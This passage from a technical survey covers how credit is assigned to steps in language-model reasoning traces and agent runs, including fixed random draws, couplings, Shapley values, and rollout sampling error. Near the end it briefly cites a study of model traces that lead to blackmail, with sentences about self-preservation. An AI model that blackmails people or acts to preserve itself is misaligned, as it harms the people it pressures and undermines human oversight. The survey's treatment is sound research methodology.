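Oberst and Sontag show this with four possible results, which have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20. Another common way to draw is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into sections of these lengths, pick a random number and see which section contains it. Suppose the draw gave result 2, so the number was between 0.25 and 0.50. A different action would have changed the probabilities to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. The same number now gives result 3 if the sections are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but result 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3.

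Data cannot show which order is right, because both orders produce the same probabilities. The switch from 2 to 3 is also strange, because the new action left the probability of 2 unchanged and lowered that of 3. Counterfactual stability rules out such a switch. With Gumbel-max, the result would either remain 2 or become 4.

Researchers can read the code that makes a language model's random draws, whereas nobody knows how nature makes the draw for a patient. According to *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), the standard sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, uses Gumbel-max. A counterfactual about a recorded run can therefore have a definite answer, but that answer depends partly on the sampling code. It could change if an engineer replaced the code with a version that left the model's probabilities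 the same.

The same is true of the probability that a step was necessary. Rollouts could only place it between 29% and 71% in the earlier example, while fixed draws would give a single number. Oberst and Sontag discuss an assumption called *monotonicity*, under which a helpful step never turns a success into a failure when the draws are the same. The probability would then be 29%, but we can't test the assumption with data. Gumbel-max doesn't guarantee monotonicity for a final answer hundreds of tokens later, because its stability applies to one token at a time.

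Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, raise a different objection to reusing the draws. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the alternative situation, it meets a lion and option 2 is to confront it. Reusing the draws makes the token "2" more likely again, which turns a cautious agent into a reckless one. They suggest carrying over the meaning of the choice, such as whether it was cautious, instead of the token. This gives more sensible answers for agents that choose from numbered lists, but the researcher has to decide which features of a choice count as its meaning.

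### Fixed draws on the four-step chain

Mahale uses common random numbers to define a second effect. The researcher redraws one step, then regenerates the later steps from the changed text, reusing their recorded random draws.

In the recorded run, the draw for the tool call was 0.770, which is below 0.9, so the tool call copies the retrieval's value. Redrawing step 0 now changes nothing, because the retrieval reuses its own draw and comes out as 1 again. Redrawing the retrieval gives 0 half the time, and the tool call then copies the 0, so the outcome drops from 1 to an average of 0.5, an effect of −0.50. The effects of the four steps are 0, −0.50, 0 and −0.05, so both irrelevant steps have an effect of exactly zero.

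However, the retrieval's estimated influence can also be exactly zero. In one run out of ten, the draw for the tool call is 0.9 or higher, and the tool call gives 0 if the retrieval gives 1, and 1 if the retrieval gives 0. The outcome is 0.5 either way, so changing the retrieval with the draws fixed has no effect on the outcome, even though the retrieval feeds into it in two ways. More rollouts wouldn't help, because the two influences cancel exactly.

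The exact cancellation depends on w being 0.5 and disappeared when Mahale tried other weights. A partial cancellation could still make an important step look minor. Mahale concludes that a zero from fixed draws doesn't show that a step did nothing.

The zero is still the correct answer to the counterfactual question, since a different retrieval wouldn't have changed the result of that run. The advantage measures how much a step changed the value, and it isn't zero for the retrieval on the same run. If the retrieval gave 1, the value rose from 0.5 to 0.95 after it and fell back to 0.5 when the tool call did the opposite, so the advantages are 0.45 for the retrieval and −0.45 for the tool call. These two numbers are more useful than a zero to a developer who wants to find the steps that moved the run toward or away from a result.

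### Sharing draws to reduce noise

Common random numbers can also be used without the recorded run's draws, by generating new draws for each pair of rollouts and using them for both members. The average difference is the same as with separate draws, but it may take fewer rollouts to estimate.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues give the formula for this. For two outcomes X and Y:

variance with separate draws = variance with shared draws + 2 × covariance of X and Y under shared draws

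Sharing draws therefore helps if the two rollouts tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a step raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%. With separate draws, the difference between two rollouts has a variance of about 0.50. If shared draws made the rollouts agree as often as possible, they would disagree only 5% of the time and the variance would be about 0.05, so a tenth as many rollouts would give the same precision. Sharing helps less when the effect is large. For step 305 in the geometry example, which raised the chance from 52% to 94%, even maximum agreement would cut the variance by only about 20%.

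Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the same computer science questions and found that shared draws reduced the number of samples needed by 40%. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models and disappeared for very different ones. The 40% result comes from multiple-choice questions that the models answered with a single letter, so it is weak evidence about reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens.

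Sharing draws changes how often one rollout beats the other, but not the average difference. Suppose a question has two possible one-token answers, and the success rate is 70% with a step and 50% without it. The version without the step does better in 15% of pairs with separate draws, and in none with shared draws and a stable sampler. A researcher who reports the share of pairs in which a step made things worse therefore has to state how the draws were paired.

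Random draws are easiest to share in a simulator, which can save its entire state, including that of the random number generator. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, replays single moments of a simulated fire with and without one agent's attempt to suppress it, using the same random draws for the fire's spread in both versions. The measured benefit is never negative, because suppression can't make a fire worse in this simulator. With separate draws, it could be negative if the fire happened to spread further in the version with suppression.

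Even there, the advantage of sharing draws fades over time. Moghaddasi also replayed each of an agent's 20 possible actions to the end of the episode, using the same sets of draws for every action. In the largest test, 256 replays per action were still too few to rank the actions reliably.

### Direct and mediated effects

To measure a direct effect, the researcher redraws a step and *pins* every later step to its recorded value. In Mahale's chain, the tool call stays at 1 while the redrawn retrieval is 0 half the time. The average outcome is 0.75, so the direct effect of the retrieval is −0.25. The total effect with fixed draws is −0.50. Subtracting the direct effect leaves a *mediated effect* of −0.25, which passes through the tool call.

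The table gives all the measures for the recorded run. The advantages are positive because they measure what the recorded step added, while the other columns measure what redrawing that step would change.

| Step | Fresh draws, compared with recorded outcome | Advantage | Fixed draws | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (irrelevant) | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (retrieval) | −0.50 | 0.45 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
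| 2 (irrelevant) | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (tool call) | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Chatzi and colleagues measured both kinds of effect in a language model. They had it invent census records that listed each person's sex, then details such as marital status and occupation, and then income. To get the total effect of sex on income, they changed the sex and regenerated everything after it. To get the direct effect, they changed the sex but kept the details in between, and regenerated the record from income onward. In both cases, most incomes stayed the same or fell when a man was changed to a woman, and most stayed the same or rose when a woman was changed to a man. The total effect varied more from person to person. These effects weren't visible in the original records, because the median income was the same for both sexes.

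In reasoning text, the researcher has to let the model write the final answer again, because if the answer were also held fixed, the outcome couldn't change and every direct effect would be zero.

Pinned steps may also no longer make sense after a redraw. In Mahale's chain, when the redraw changes the retrieval to 0, the agent would keep the tool call at 1 only 10% of the time. Averaging this with the cases where the retrieval stays at 1 gives 50%, whatever the value of q, so Mahale recommends reporting the two cases separately. Similarly, if a new step in a calculation gives 12 instead of 15 but the pinned next line is still "15 × 4 = 60", the model's answer may depend mostly on how it handles the contradiction. Pinning works better for the census records, because most occupations are plausible for either sex.

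The mediated effect divided by the total effect can't always be read as the share that passed through later steps, because the ratio can exceed 100% when the direct and mediated effects have opposite signs. Mahale gives an example by changing the outcome formula to y = 0.2 × (step 1) − 0.8 × (step 3). Redrawing the retrieval then has a direct effect of −0.10 and a mediated effect of +0.40, for a total of +0.30 and a ratio of 4/3. Ranking steps by this ratio would place the retrieval above a step that works entirely through later steps, which has a ratio of 1.

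This could easily happen in practice, for example if a retrieved document supports approving a loan but also causes a later check to raise a warning. Mahale planned to rank steps by the ratio until noticing the problem, and later found that statisticians had described it decades earlier. The two effects are easy to understand when reported separately with their signs, so the ratio adds little.

### Keeping two texts aligned

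Fixed draws are useful only if the two versions of a text still get mostly the same tokens after the changed step. From that step on, their prefixes differ, so the model assigns different probabilities to the next token. The *total variation distance* measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between them, and ranges from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with no token in common.

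No method can make two draws agree more often than 1 minus this distance. *Maximal coupling* reaches this limit. It draws a token for the first text and always reuses it for the second if it is at least as likely there. Otherwise, it reuses the token with a probability equal to its probability in the second text divided by its probability in the first. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens that are more likely in the second text than in the first. This requires both sets of probabilities, which Mahale estimates takes one extra run of the model per step.

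A simpler method uses one random number between 0 and 1 for both texts, with the tokens laid out in sections as in the example with four results. It does worse because a change in one token's probability shifts the boundaries of all the tokens after it. Mahale compared the methods on invented probabilities for 32 tokens. At a distance of 0.18, maximal coupling agreed 82% of the time and the simpler method 41%. With 100,000 tokens, closer to the size of a real vocabulary, the simpler method's agreement fell as low as 0.4% at the same distance. The 82% holds for any probabilities at that distance, but the simpler method's figures varied greatly with how Mahale constructed the probabilities. None of these figures comes from a language model.

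Gumbel-max is a better alternative than these results might suggest. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024) prove in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* that, with shared Gumbel numbers, two draws agree with probability at least (1 − d)/(1 + d), where d is the total variation distance between their distributions. At a distance of 0.18 this is about 69%, regardless of vocabulary size. They also tested the method on real next-token probabilities from a large and a small version of Google's Gemma model, and the agreement rate was often close to the maximum possible. This is probably good enough for most purposes, and each text can be sampled without knowing the other's probabilities.

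Over long texts, even maximal coupling can't prevent divergence. With 82% agreement at each token, two 29-token sentences would match completely about 0.3% of the time. After a mismatch the prefixes differ more, which tends to lower agreement further. Each draw is also tied to a position in the text, so if one version contains an extra word, every later draw applies to a different part of the sentence. Fixed draws are therefore most promising for small edits and for steps close to the end of a trace.

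### Limits set by the server

All of this assumes that the same prefix and the same random draws produce the same token. Thinking Machines found that server load can change the token, which breaks this assumption. This undermines the method, whose main attraction is that irrelevant steps get an estimated effect of exactly zero.

Mahale advises using software whose calculations don't depend on how many requests the server handles together, and keeping the hardware and software versions the same, because a change in either can alter the text. Shah found that a model running locally, with a fixed seed and one request at a time, reproduced its output exactly. Users of hosted models usually can't control these conditions or supply their own random draws.

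Researchers can measure how much error remains by replaying the run without changing anything. Shah reports how often the replayed actions match the recorded ones. Mahale proposes not reporting any effect smaller than the variation across these replays. For example, if the outcome differs in 4% of them, an apparent 3-point effect from changing a step could come entirely from the server.

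## Dividing credit among steps with Shapley values

Sometimes a run fails only because two mistakes occurred together. A measure that changes one step at a time can then assign full blame to each mistake or none to either. The *Shapley value* divides a total among contributors whose contributions depend on one another. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 for games in which several players earn a payoff together.

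### Coalitions of steps

In a trace, the players are the T steps. A *coalition* S is a set of steps that the researcher holds at their recorded text while the model redraws the others. Its value v(S) is the probability that the resulting run ends in the recorded outcome. Suppose a run has three steps and the coalition contains only step 2. The model writes a new first step, the software pastes in the recorded second step, and the model then writes the third step and finishes the run. The share of these rollouts that end in the recorded outcome estimates v(S). If the researcher holds every step, the run repeats and v is 1, while with no steps held, v is the prefix value at the start.

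Now suppose the researcher starts with no steps held and adds them one at a time. The change in v when a step joins is its *marginal contribution*, which depends on the steps that joined before it. The Shapley value of step i is its average marginal contribution over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (T − |S| − 1)! / T!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every coalition S that doesn't include step i, and |S| is the number of steps in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the steps in S come before step i.

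This formula is the only one that satisfies all four of these axioms. *Efficiency* means that the values add up to v with all steps held minus v with none held. *Symmetry* means that two steps get equal values if they would add the same amount to every coalition. *Null player* means that a step that never changes v gets a value of zero. *Linearity* means that if the outcome score is a weighted sum of two scores, each step's value is the same weighted sum of its values for those scores.

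### A failure that needs two mistakes

Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong. Each goes wrong with probability 0.3, independently of the other, and in the recorded run both did. If the model redraws both steps, the run fails 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If the researcher keeps one mistake and the model redraws the other step, the run fails 30% of the time. If the researcher keeps both mistakes, it always fails. The four coalition values are 0.09, 0.3, 0.3 and 1.

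In either of the two possible orders, the first mistake added raises v from 0.09 to 0.3, a contribution of 0.21, and the second raises it from 0.3 to 1, a contribution of 0.70. Each mistake comes first in one order and second in the other, so each has a Shapley value of (0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455. The two values sum to 0.91, the difference between a 9% risk of failure and certain failure.

Redrawing one step while keeping the mistake in the other lowers the failure rate from 1 to 0.3, so each step seems responsible for 0.70. Together the two effects add up to 1.40, which is more than the entire failure rate. Shah calls this double-counting. The leave-one-out effect, which also excludes redraws that repeat the same mistake, would be 1 for each step, for a total of 2.

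One-at-a-time differences can also miss a cause. If either mistake is enough to make the run fail, the coalition values are 0.51, 1, 1 and 1. Redrawing either step alone doesn't change the outcome, because the other mistake still causes the failure. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) makes this point about training on several solutions that share the same line of reasoning. Removing one solution makes little difference while the others remain, whereas the Shapley value divides the credit equally among them.

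| Measure | Both mistakes needed: step 1, step 2 | Total | One mistake enough: step 1, step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.455, 0.455 | 0.91 | 0.245, 0.245 | 0.49 |
| Advantage | 0.21, 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.49, 0 | 0.49 |
| Redraw one step, hold the other | 0.70, 0.70 | 1.40 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Shah tested a Shapley estimator on a simulated run in which two mistakes were needed and a third step was irrelevant. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the mistakes and about 0 for the irrelevant step. They summed to 0.909, and the correct total was 0.91. Shah's single-step method, which redraws a step and everything after it, overcounted on the same run. The test shows that the estimator works when any combination of steps makes sense, which is often untrue of real text.

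### Advantages as credit in order of time

The advantages in the table, like those for any trace, are the steps' marginal contributions in the order the model wrote them. If the researcher holds the first k steps fixed and the model redraws the rest, the coalition is a prefix and its v is the prefix value, so adding the next step changes v by that step's advantage. Advantages and Shapley values have the same total because, in every order, the values in between cancel when the marginal contributions are added up.

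The two methods differ in how they assign the *interaction*, the part of the total that neither step produces alone. When both mistakes are needed, each adds 0.21 by itself but together they add 0.91, so the interaction is 0.91 − 0.21 − 0.21 = 0.49. The Shapley value splits this equally between the two steps, while time order assigns all of it to the second step.

In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) generalised the formula by letting some orders count more than others. This keeps efficiency, linearity and the null player condition but gives up symmetry. They propose, as one option, using only orders in which causes come before their effects. If the complete order is known, only one such order remains, so advantages are asymmetric Shapley values for the time order of the steps.

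One study assigned credit in time order for a model that detects epileptic seizures from one second of brain activity, recorded as 178 measurements. The credit per measurement fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25, because the later ones added little new information. Ordinary Shapley values spread the credit over the whole second.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, instead keep all the orders and change the definition of v. In their example, a model predicts bike rentals from the season and the temperature. Observing a warm day makes summer more likely, but warming the air would not change the season. They therefore calculate v by intervention, as if someone had set the temperature. Shah's coalitions work the same way, since holding a later step does not affect how the model redraws the earlier ones. For a prefix, observation and intervention give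 the same v because all the held steps come before the redrawn ones.

### Equal credit or time order

Symmetry is easy to justify when the contributors have no order. *ShapE-GRPO* (2026), for instance, uses Shapley values to share a reward among a set of candidate answers, and the reward doesn't depend on how the candidates are listed. Steps do have an order, but it can be arbitrary. Suppose an agent should check a customer's identity and purchase date before it pays a refund, and it forgets both checks. If either check alone would have prevented the failure, assigning blame in time order puts most of it on whichever check the agent would have made second.

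The imbalance grows with the number of steps. If a task requires 13 correct steps and each has a 50% chance, the last step has an advantage of 0.5 and the first has an advantage of about 0.0001. Each step has a Shapley value of about 0.077. Equal credit seems fairer, since making any one of the steps reliable would double the success rate.

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) argue that advantages also undervalue choices that create an opportunity. In their example, an agent that acts at random first chooses between two branches. In the first branch, its last action determines whether it gets a reward, while in the second a coin flip does. Both branches start with a 50% chance of reward, so the choice has an advantage of zero. If the agent picks the first branch and then acts correctly, the Shapley values in a two-step version are 0.125 for the choice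 and 0.375 for the action. The 0.125 is debatable, because the choice led to a reward only through an action that the agent takes half the time.

The case for time order is strongest when a later step only carries out an earlier one. In Shah's refund example, suppose the agent decides to grant the refund 30% of the time and always does what it decided. The advantages are 0.70 for the decision and 0 for issuing the refund. But holding either step fixed guarantees a refund, so each has a Shapley value of 0.35, even though Shah says it would be a mistake to blame the step that issues the refund.

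Heskes and colleagues object that asymmetric values can change greatly when someone assumes an order between two features that don't influence each other. They still think these values may be preferable when the features have a clear order in time, as the steps in a trace do. *cc-Shapley* (2026) criticises asymmetric values for behaving inconsistently when a feature is an effect of the outcome, but no step in a trace comes after the trace's outcome.

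Intuition doesn't settle how to divide credit among steps. In *The good, the bad, and the timely*, Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014) found that when two people did the same thing one after the other, subjects tended to call the later person the cause. This tendency almost disappeared when only the earlier person had broken a rule. Heskes and colleagues cite other work suggesting that people mostly credit the root cause of a chain of events.

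Advantages show where a run's likely outcome changed, but Shapley values are more useful for comparing a few mistakes that may have worked together, because the first mistake could have a misleadingly low advantage.

A compromise is to average only over orders that respect known dependencies. Two independent database lookups could then swap places, but a decision would always come before its execution. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) shows that restricting the orders can also make an exact calculation feasible in some cases where the ordinary Shapley value is intractable.

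### Later steps that no longer fit

For text, Shapley values have another problem that advantages avoid. In a run of 10 steps, only 11 of the 1,024 coalitions are prefixes. Every other coalition keeps a later step fixed while the model resamples an earlier one, and the two may not fit together.

In the refund example, the model may now decide to refuse the refund, and the software then pastes in the recorded action that pays it. The agent would never refuse a refund and then pay it, yet issuing the refund has a Shapley value of 0.35 because of these rollouts. Frye and colleagues describe the same problem in census data, where a calculation can combine "never married" with "husband".

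Agent runs add another difficulty because an action held fixed now runs in a changed environment. It may refer to a file that the agent did not create in the new run. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, use Shah's tool as their example of attribution by intervention and note that hidden state and outside services limit such comparisons.

Li and colleagues avoid mismatches by reusing a held action only if the agent is in the same state as in the recorded run. Otherwise the agent chooses again. This works in small games, where different actions often lead back to the same state. In text, the state is the whole prefix, which almost never matches once the model has rewritten a sentence.

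Applied to text, this rule would give credit even to irrelevant steps. Suppose the first of two sentences has no effect and the second has an advantage of 0.40. Resampling the first changes the prefix, so the rule also resamples the second, and each sentence gets 0.20 credit.

Another option is to redraw the earlier steps so that they lead naturally to the held one. The text would then make sense, but the held step would get credit for what it reveals about earlier steps as well as for what it causes. Sampling such text would also be hard, because language models generate text from start to end.

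### Estimating the values by sampling

The number of coalitions doubles with each added step. He et al. mention this computational burden when they compare Shapley values with differences between prefix values. The failed runs that Canale and Soulis studied averaged 66 steps, and a run of that length has more than 70 billion billion coalitions.

*Permutation sampling*, which Castro, Gómez and Tejada described in 2009, uses a random sample of orders instead. The software shuffles the steps and starts with none held. It estimates v from K rollouts, holds the first step in the shuffled order, estimates v again, and records the difference as that step's marginal contribution. It adds the remaining steps in the same way until all are held, then repeats with another order. The average of a step's marginal contributions over M orders estimates its Shapley value.

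Each order needs T estimates of v, because the outcome with every step held is already known. The total is M × T × K rollouts, compared with T × K for the advantages. With M = 50 orders, T = 66 steps and K = 20 rollouts per coalition, that is 66,000 rollouts instead of 1,320. Most of these rollouts begin near the start of the run, so they take longer than those from late prefixes.

Shah reduces the noise with *antithetic pairing*, which follows each random order with its reverse, so a step that joins early in one joins late in the other. When both mistakes are needed, a step contributes 0.21 if it joins first and 0.70 if it joins second, so an estimate from random orders depends partly on how often each order is drawn. With 50 random orders and 20 rollouts per coalition, the standard error is about 0.04. Using 25 pairs instead lowers it to about 0.016 with the same number of rollouts, because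 every pair includes both orders. Longer runs have many more possible orders, so pairing usually can't remove all the variation that comes from which orders are drawn.

Shah estimates a coalition again each time it comes up in a new order, because storing and reusing the first estimate would hide its error. Suppose 20 rollouts per coalition give estimates of 0.10 with neither mistake held, 0.20 with the first and 0.30 with the second. If these were reused, every antithetic pair would give the first step a value of (0.10 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.40. After 100 pairs, the software would report 0.40 with no uncertainty, although the true value is 0.455.

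Fresh rollouts make the pairs differ, and the spread shows how uncertain the average is. Reusing estimates is still reasonable if the researcher calculates the uncertainty from the number of rollouts behind each estimate. For a run with only a few steps, reusing estimates is probably more efficient.

Li and colleagues sample coalitions rather than orders. In each rollout, the agent redraws a random set of actions, and the result updates the estimates for all T actions, with positive weights for the redrawn actions and negative weights for the rest. They calculate that this reduces the computation from T² × M to T × M, where M is the number of sampled coalitions.

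The estimates become noisy when success depends on a long chain of correct actions. In one test, the agent had to choose correctly up to 25 times in a row to earn the full reward. Redrawing a random set of actions almost always broke the chain, so most rollouts returned zero, and performance declined as the chain grew. The same problem could arise in a long proof if one wrong step would ruin it.

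### Tokens, reasoning steps and agents

Much of the work that applies Shapley values to language models doesn't redraw any text, which takes less computation but changes what the values mean. In *SCAR*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide the reward for a generated text among its tokens, phrases or sentences to train the model. They write that v would ideally be the expected reward when the model samples the missing pieces again. In practice, they leave the missing pieces blank and score what remains with a *reward model*, a separate model trained to predict human preferences.

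In a film review that called some scenes "disturbing to sit through" but the story "moving", every word in the first phrase got negative credit and "moving" got the most positive credit. These numbers show how the reward model scores a text with gaps, but not what the language model would have written instead.

The credit was nevertheless useful for training. Summaries from the model trained this way beat those from standard training 61% of the time when another language model judged them. Cao and colleagues also limited the computation by treating groups of neighbouring pieces as blocks, so the number of evaluations grows with the square of the number of pieces instead of doubling with each added piece. They note that the method may not suit mathematics problems where only the final answer can be checked, because a partial solution then has no meaningful score.

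*SalaMAnder* (2025) calculates Shapley values for the mathematical expressions in a chain of thought, and acknowledges that dependence between them causes problems. In *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the players include reasoning steps in the training examples, and v comes from a model trained only on the chosen steps. These values therefore measure the effect of training on a step, while resampling measures the effect of a step the model wrote.

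When several agents work together, the players can be the agents instead of their individual steps. There are usually few agents, so it may be possible to calculate their values exactly. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calculates the values exactly for small groups and samples orders for larger ones. It first subtracts the cost of running each agent, so that an expensive agent doesn't get full credit for good work.

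A method described as using Shapley values may not average over coalitions. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes its credit for agents as an approximation of the Shapley value, but its method removes one agent at a time and records the change in the score. As with steps, this can overcount agents that are needed together and give no credit to agents that duplicate each other's work.

In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) use Shapley values to explain how a single action produces its effect. In one of their simulations, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of succeeding. They attribute 46% of this effect to what the clinician and the AI would have done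 differently afterwards, and the rest to changes in the patient's condition. They then use the Shapley value to divide the 46% between the clinician and the AI, which requires only four coalitions because there are two players.

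## Sampling error and the number of rollouts needed

Every measure described so far is an expected value that researchers estimate from a limited number of rollouts, so sampling the same prefix again would give a somewhat different estimate. With the usual 50 or 100 rollouts per prefix, this random error is often larger than the effect of the step.

### The error in one advantage

When each rollout scores 0 or 1, the number of successes in n rollouts follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The estimated prefix value then has a variance of V(1 − V)/n. An advantage is the difference between two such estimates from separate sets of rollouts, so the variances add up. With Q as the value after the step:

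variance of estimated A = Q(1 − Q)/n + V(1 − V)/n

The square root of this variance is the standard error. An estimate usually falls within about two standard errors of the true value.

For step 305 in the geometry example, the variance is 0.94 × 0.06/50 + 0.52 × 0.48/50 ≈ 0.0061, and the standard error is about 0.08. The 95% confidence interval for the advantage of 0.42 therefore runs from about 0.27 to 0.57. The step clearly mattered, but 50 rollouts give only a rough idea of how much. The standard error is largest, at 0.10, when both values are near 0.5, so a step with no effect can easily seem to change the outcome by 10 percentage points. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts.

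Estimates for neighbouring steps aren't independent, because both use the rollouts from the prefix between the two steps. If those rollouts succeed unusually often, the first step's advantage comes out too high and the second's too low by the same amount. The covariance of the two errors is −V(1 − V)/n, where V is the value of the shared prefix. If the prefixes before, between and after the two steps have similar values, the correlation is about −0.5. Noise therefore tends to push the estimates for neighbouring steps in opposite directions, and a reader could mistake a step that seems to hurt followed by one that seems to help for an error and its correction.

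Researchers could avoid the correlation by sampling new rollouts for each comparison, but this would require twice as many rollouts. Doubling the number of rollouts per shared prefix is a better use of the same compute, because it halves the variance of every advantage. Sharing also helps when researchers add up the advantages in a passage, because the errors at the prefixes in between cancel, so the total effect of a 30-sentence passage has about the same standard error as the effect of one sentence.

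### The smallest effect a test can detect

The *power* of a statistical test is the chance that it detects a real effect. Du and colleagues use a standard formula for the smallest difference that a test at the 5% significance level detects 80% of the time:

smallest detectable difference ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2V(1 − V)/n)

An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to be significant, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). With V = 0.5 and n = 50, the standard error, √(V/n), is 0.10, so the smallest detectable difference is 0.28. Detecting a difference of 0.10 requires n = 2 × 0.25 × (2.8/0.10)² = 392 rollouts from each prefix.

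The table gives the number of rollouts per prefix for other differences. Fewer are needed when the outcome's probability is far from 0.5, though the formula is less reliable when n is small and the probability is close to 0 or 1.

| Difference to detect | n when V is 0.5 | n when V is 0.1 or 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 44 | 16 |
| 0.20 | 98 | 35 |
| 0.10 | 392 | 141 |
| 0.05 | 1,568 | 564 |

With 50 rollouts and a value near 0.5, a test would detect a true difference of 0.10 only about 17% of the time, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that a step did nothing. Bogdan et al. and Macar et al. used 100 rollouts per sentence, which is enough to detect a difference of about 0.20.

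### Why estimated divergences are too high

Sampling errors in an estimated advantage can be positive or negative, so they cancel out on average. But KL divergence, which some studies use to measure a step's importance, is never negative. Any random difference between two sets of rollouts makes the estimated divergence positive, even if the step had no effect.

The approximate size of this bias is easy to derive. Suppose a step has no effect, so both sets of n rollouts come from the same distribution over K possible answers. For small differences, the divergence is about half the sum, over all answers, of the squared difference between the two estimated probabilities divided by the true probability. For an answer with probability p, the squared difference averages 2p(1 − p)/n. Dividing this by p and halving it gives (1 − p)/n. Since the probabilities of the K answers add up to 1, the sum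 is:

expected divergence when nothing differs ≈ (K − 1)/n

With two possible outcomes, the bias in the estimated divergence is 0.02 for 50 rollouts and 0.01 for 100. With six outcomes and 100 rollouts, it is 0.05. If the probability of one of two outcomes really changes from 50% to 60%, the divergence is about 0.02, which is about as large as the bias at 50 rollouts. These bias values are approximate and assume that every outcome occurs at least several times. For rarer outcomes, the bias depends on how the researcher handles counts of zero.

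Counterfactual importance has a larger bias because it uses only the rollouts in which the model wrote something with a different meaning. If m rollouts remain, the expected divergence is about (K − 1)/2 × (1/m + 1/n). Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable when fewer than about 10 remain. With m = 10, n = 100 rollouts after the step and K = 2 outcomes, the bias is 0.055.

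The bias also depends on how many outcomes the researcher counts. Bogdan and colleagues define importance using the full distribution of final answers. The LessWrong forum post *exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads* instead describes the calculation as a divergence between accuracies, which allows only two outcomes, correct or incorrect. If 50 of 100 rollouts remain after filtering, the bias is 0.015 with two outcomes and 0.135 with ten common answers.

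Some published values are well below these levels. Macar and colleagues studied model traces that lead to blackmail, using 100 rollouts per sentence and six categories of response. With a stricter measure, which requires the sentence's content to stay absent from the rest of the rollout, they report an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003 for sentences about self-preservation. With 100 rollouts on each side of the comparison, the bias alone would be about 0.05 if all six categories were common, and about 0.01 if responses were classified only as blackmail or no blackmail.

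Unless nearly all the rollouts ended the same way, these values can't be plain averages of divergences estimated separately for each sentence. Pooling rollouts from many sentences before calculating the divergence would lower the bias, as would adjusting the counts so that the two distributions are more alike. The values are therefore hard to compare with those from other studies.

Comparing kinds of sentences within one study is safer, but the bias can differ between kinds. Macar and colleagues found that planning sentences had higher importance than self-preservation sentences and were harder to remove, because the model tended to write the same idea again later. If fewer rollouts without the idea were available for planning sentences, their estimates had a larger upward bias, which could explain part of the gap. In Bogdan and colleagues' data, the bias probably reduces the main difference,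 which is that planning sentences had higher importance than calculations. Planning sentences had more replacements with a different meaning, so their upward bias should be smaller.

Averaging over more sentences doesn't remove the bias. A researcher can estimate it by pooling the rollouts from before and after a step, splitting them at random into two groups of the original sizes and calculating the divergence between them. The average over many random splits shows how large the divergence would be if the step had no effect. For most purposes, the advantage is simpler to use.

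### Testing every step in a trace

A trace of 300 steps gives 300 advantages to test. If none of the steps had any effect, tests at the 5% level would still flag about 15 of them. With 50 rollouts per prefix and values near 0.5, the largest estimated advantage would typically be close to 0.3, so a researcher who picks the step with the highest estimate would see what looks like a large effect even when there is none.

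The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 300 tests, an estimate then has to be about 3.8 standard errors from zero to count as significant. The smallest difference detectable with 50 rollouts rises from 0.28 to 0.46, and detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 1,060 rollouts instead of 392. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged steps, instead of the chance of having any. It still loses much of the power of uncorrected tests when only a few steps in a long trace matter.

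Reporting only the statistically significant steps also exaggerates their effects. Suppose a step's true advantage is 0.10 and the standard error is also 0.10. The estimate is significant only if it reaches about 0.20, and estimates that do so average about 0.25, two and a half times the true advantage.

### Finding changepoints

Du and colleagues get more statistical power from the same rollouts by pooling them across consecutive steps where the value stays the same. If the value is constant for 25 steps, with 50 rollouts from each prefix, all 1,250 rollouts estimate the same number. The researcher then has to find the *changepoints*, where the value moves from one level to another.

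Bigelow and colleagues had already looked for changepoints in 2024. They reduced the outcome distribution at each token to its distance from the distribution at the start, and accepted a changepoint in a trace if it was at least nine times as well supported as no changepoint. This method can miss some forks, because if the likely answer changes from A to B and later from B to C, the distributions for B and C may be equally far from the starting one. Du and colleagues work directly with the number of rollouts at each prefix that give the chosen answer.

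Their procedure starts with an algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), which divides the trace into segments. It assumes one constant success rate in each segment, and the cost of a segment measures how badly its best-fitting rate explains the counts. The cost is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed rollouts under that rate:

cost = −[K ln(K/N) + (N − K) ln(1 − K/N)]

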